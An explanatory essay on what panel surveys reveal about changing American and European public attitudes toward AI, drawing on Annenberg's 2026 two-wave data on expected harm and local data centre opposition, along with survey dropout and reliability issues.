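Many Americans changed their answers about AI over a few months in 2026, even though the national average hardly moved. Panel data, which come from asking the same people at two or more times, reveal these changes. But researchers have published very little panel research on how worry about AI changes with age, or on whether people become less worried after they start using it.

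### What following the same people adds

A repeated cross-section, which puts the same question to a new sample each time, can't show how many people changed their minds. Suppose that in the spring 40 out of 100 people expect AI to do harm, and in the autumn 40 of the same 100 do. They might be the same 40 people, or 20 of them might have changed their minds while 20 others moved the opposite way. A repeated cross-section would give the same result in both cases, even though 40 people changed their minds in the second. The replacement calculation for Pew's under-30s has the same limit.

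Pew and Gallup both draw their samples from standing panels, so they could compare some individuals over time. They usually publish their AI results as repeated cross-sections instead, as Gallup (2026) did with its Gen Z surveys. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses Pew's data as a single snapshot, and notes that the data therefore cannot show whether using AI shapes attitudes or attitudes lead people to use AI.

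Several studies look like panels but question different people each time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes its American surveys from 2021 and 2023 as longitudinal, but the researchers excluded anyone who had taken an earlier one. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* calls its two German surveys "merely two snapshots". When each survey uses a new sample, opinion can appear to change because different kinds of people agreed to take part, as *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare* warns about its own American data.

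The Swiss study by Baumann and colleagues also appears to have used separate samples, of about 1,500 people each, 17 months apart. In early 2022, people aged 40 to 64 rated decisions by AI 0.23 points less acceptable on a five-point scale than under-40s did, after allowing for education, politics and other traits. By summer 2023, the gap was only 0.05 points and could have been due to chance. The 0.18-point change is smaller than its margin of error, about 0.24 points, so the age gap may not have narrowed.

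### Annenberg's two interviews in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, and interviewed 1,241 of them (93%) again in June and July. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover everyone in each survey. The last two show the average change in each person's answer among the 1,241 interviewed twice.

| Answer | Spring (%) | Summer (%) | Change in the same people (points) | 95% range |
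|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9 | 39.5 | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4 | 67.9 | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Government has done too much | 8.2 | 8.3 | −0.6 | −3.1 to +1.9 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9 | 60.6 | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3 | 14.4 | −7.1 | −10.1 to −4.0 |

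Only the changes on data centres are too large to be due to chance. People became much more hostile to data centres near their homes without becoming more pessimistic about what AI would do to the country.

Annenberg does not publish how many individuals changed their answers, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate. The more people switch in either direction, the more individual changes vary, and the wider the margin on their average. The margin on expected harm is 3.7 points, which means a standard error of about 1.9 points. If weighting reduces precision as much as it does in the full survey, the 1,241 people provide as much information as 743 chosen by simple random sampling. The share who switched is then approximately:

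743 × 0.0189² ≈ 0.27

About a quarter of the panel started or stopped expecting harm over four months. About 13% started and 14% stopped, so the average barely moved.

The same method, after allowing for the net change, suggests that about a quarter also started or stopped opposing local data centres, with about 19% starting and only 7% stopping. Individual opinion was therefore about equally changeable on both subjects, but the averages behaved differently because most of the switches on data centres were towards opposition.

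Opposition to data centres rose in every age group: from 58% to 70% among adults under 30, 52% to 60% among those aged 30 to 49, 45% to 58% among those aged 50 to 64, and 41% to 57% among those aged 65 and over. The differences between these rises could easily be due to chance. Annenberg reports individual changes only for the whole panel, so its data do not yet show whether young people change their minds about AI more often than older people.

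### What a correlation of 0.64 means

Annenberg also measured how well people's spring answers predicted their summer answers. For AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most people who were pessimistic in the spring were therefore still on the pessimistic side in the summer, though many had changed their answers.

This figure covers 1,089 people, presumably because the other 152 were unsure at least once. Unsure people probably have the least settled opinions, so views in the whole panel may be less stable than 0.64 suggests.

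The correlation between people's answers in two survey waves can be below 1 even if nobody's opinion changed. Someone torn between "somewhat negative" and "equally positive and negative" may choose one in March and the other in July without learning or reconsidering anything. Answers to Annenberg's question about how much people had heard about AI suggest that such noise is common. People can hardly have heard less about AI by the summer than by the spring, yet their two answers correlated at only 0.56.

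If the noise in one survey is unrelated to the noise in the other, the observed correlation is the reliability of the question multiplied by the stability of people's real opinions. Two surveys cannot separate these, because many pairs of values multiply to 0.64. A third survey could, because noise lowers the correlation between any two surveys by the same proportion, however far apart they are, while real change accumulates over time. The table shows what a third survey four months later would find if opinions kept changing at the same rate.

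| Explanation | Reliability | Real stability over four months | Correlation, first and second surveys | Correlation, first and third surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Noise and real change | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Only real change | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The correlation also doesn't measure any change that everyone shares. If every panel member had become one step more negative, the average would have shifted by a full step, but the correlation would still have been 1.

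Four months is too short to detect an effect of ageing, even with a perfectly reliable question. If ageing caused the whole age gap in Pew's August 2024 survey, about 0.4 points per year of age, concern would rise by about 0.1 points in four months. The margin of error on Annenberg's average change in expected harm is more than 30 times larger.

### Longer panels on attitudes to AI

Researchers in several countries have followed people for longer, but few have published changes in attitude by age. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of a Dutch panel repeatedly during 2023. Participants rated whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better, and how large its effect would be. Between January and October, they became slightly more positive and came to expect a smaller effect.

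Concern about AI rose sharply in Pew's American surveys during roughly the same months. The Dutch result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the researchers asked only about ChatGPT, and only people who had heard of it. They controlled for age, so they did not report whether young and old people's views changed differently.

Dubèl and colleagues also tested whether news coverage changed people's minds, by matching what each participant read with 2,056 Dutch news articles. People who encountered more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner, but the tone of the coverage had no clear effect on whether they thought it would harm society. But coverage did not become more negative over those ten months, so the study cannot show how a run of bad news would affect people's views.

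The direction of change can depend on when a study ends. Among the 114 people in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, the average score for negative attitudes rose slightly between the first and second surveys, from 3.45 to 3.54, and then fell to 3.17 by the third. If the study had ended after two surveys, it would have shown a slight rise in negative attitudes instead of a fall.

The most promising panel for studying age is also Dutch. AlgoSoc, a research consortium, surveyed about 4,000 members of the long-running LISS panel five times between March 2024 and May 2026. *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (de León, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for six surveys. AlgoSoc's public website compares the answers of four age groups over time, which shows how the groups changed but not which individuals did. Researchers with access to individual answers could calculate both.

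*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes an American panel surveyed six times, at two-month intervals, from September 2024 to July 2025. The surveys cover part of the period in which young adults' concern rose. The data could show whether a few young people changed their minds completely or many changed slightly, but the team was still analysing them in January 2026.

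New Zealand has a much larger long-running panel. RNZ's *Study suggests disadvantaged most want AI safeguards imposed* (2023) reported on a survey of nearly 50,000 panel members, in which older people were among those most in favour of stricter AI regulation. The survey compared different people at one time. Asking the same people the same question a decade later could show whether individuals come to want stricter rules as they age, though researchers would still have to allow for events in between.

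### Whether starting to use AI comes before a change in worry

To test whether using AI reassures people, researchers would need to survey the same people at least three times. They could take people who had never used AI and were equally worried in the first survey, identify those who had started using it by the second, and compare their worry in the third with that of the people who hadn't. If the new users had become less worried than the others, they would at least have started using AI before the change in worry.

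The published panels provide only part of this test. The Danish survey on AI in healthcare came closest, finding that undecided people who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to come to see benefits. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that people's use of AI in the spring did not predict their opposition to data centres in the summer. But heavy users and non-users hardly differ on data centres, so this was a weak test of whether using AI changes attitudes. Annenberg has not published the same analysis for expected harm to the country, on which the two groups differ by 25 points.

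It is also hard to identify who has started using AI. The share of Annenberg's respondents who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer, although nearly all the respondents were the same people both times. Some may have stopped using it, and others may have changed their minds about what counts as using AI. A person who moves from "never" to "a few times" may therefore be a returning user or may have understood the question differently.

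The Finnish paper *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (2025) followed 1,226 participants between 2021 and 2024. It compared individuals with themselves over time, though not on their AI use. People who felt that technology connected them with others had more favourable views of AI, and the same person's views tended to be more favourable when that feeling was stronger. Fixed traits such as a sociable personality cannot explain these changes within a person, but something else that changed, such as a new job, could have affected both the feeling of connection and the attitude.

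*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 adults in Japan for six months. Well-being is different from worry about AI, since a lonely person may find comfort in a chatbot and still fear what AI will do to jobs.

The age difference in use does not seem to be shrinking. For *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (2026), Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues surveyed a random panel of 12,224 Americans twice over a year. Younger adults used language models more, and many of the gaps in use between social groups were widening.

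### What ageing does to willingness to take risks

Panels on AI are too short to show the effects of ageing, so the best available evidence comes from longer-running panels on people's willingness to take risks. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2017) used large panels of this kind from Germany and the Netherlands. To separate the effects of ageing from those of particular years, they measured conditions in those years that might have made people more or less cautious. They found that willingness to take risks falls steadily from early adulthood until about 65, and more slowly after that.

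This supports the life-cycle argument's premise that people grow more cautious as they age, but they do so far too slowly to explain recent changes in opinion about AI. If the change is steady between the ages of 20 and 65, two years of ageing produce only about 4% of it.

Findings about general caution may not apply to opinions about a technology. Willingness to take risks mostly concerns people's own choices, such as whether to invest savings or change jobs, while worry about AI often concerns risks that companies and governments create for everyone. A cautious person may refuse to use a chatbot and still think that AI will be good for the country. Caution might have more effect on support for regulation, which rose with age in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study even among people who saw AI as equally risky.

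Researchers could test whether general caution affects attitudes to AI by asking the same people about both for many years. If it does, people whose willingness to take risks falls fastest should also become more worried about AI, or at least keener to regulate it.

### Dropout and repeated interviews

Panels lose members, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. In Dubèl and colleagues' study, 2,216 people took the first survey and 1,128 took the fifth, about 51%. If the people who stayed had not changed their views, but the share of leavers who expected harm had risen by 10 points, the share across the original panel would have risen by about 5 points and the researchers would have seen no change. Annenberg's panel lost only 7% of its members, so with the same difference its researchers would have missed a rise of less than 1 point.

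Researchers can reduce dropout by paying people to stay. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey*, part of Faller and colleagues' study, offered payments that rose with each survey and a $10 bonus for completing all six. Higher payments may also keep people who have lost interest and answer carelessly, which would add noise to the data.

Repeated interviews can also change what people think. Someone Annenberg asked about data centres in February may have paid more attention to news about them and formed a firmer opinion by June. Participants also learn how questionnaires work. Some people in the Dutch study who had heard of ChatGPT later claimed that they had not. Dubèl and colleagues removed them from the analysis because they might have discovered that this answer let them skip the follow-up questions.

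Pollsters can measure the effect of repeated interviews by comparing panel members with people answering for the first time. Annenberg's summer survey included only 79 people who had not taken part in the spring, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points for that group. Other polls provide a better check. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a Politico and Public First poll that also found falling support for data centres in 2026. Annenberg's repeated questions are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the shift in its panel.
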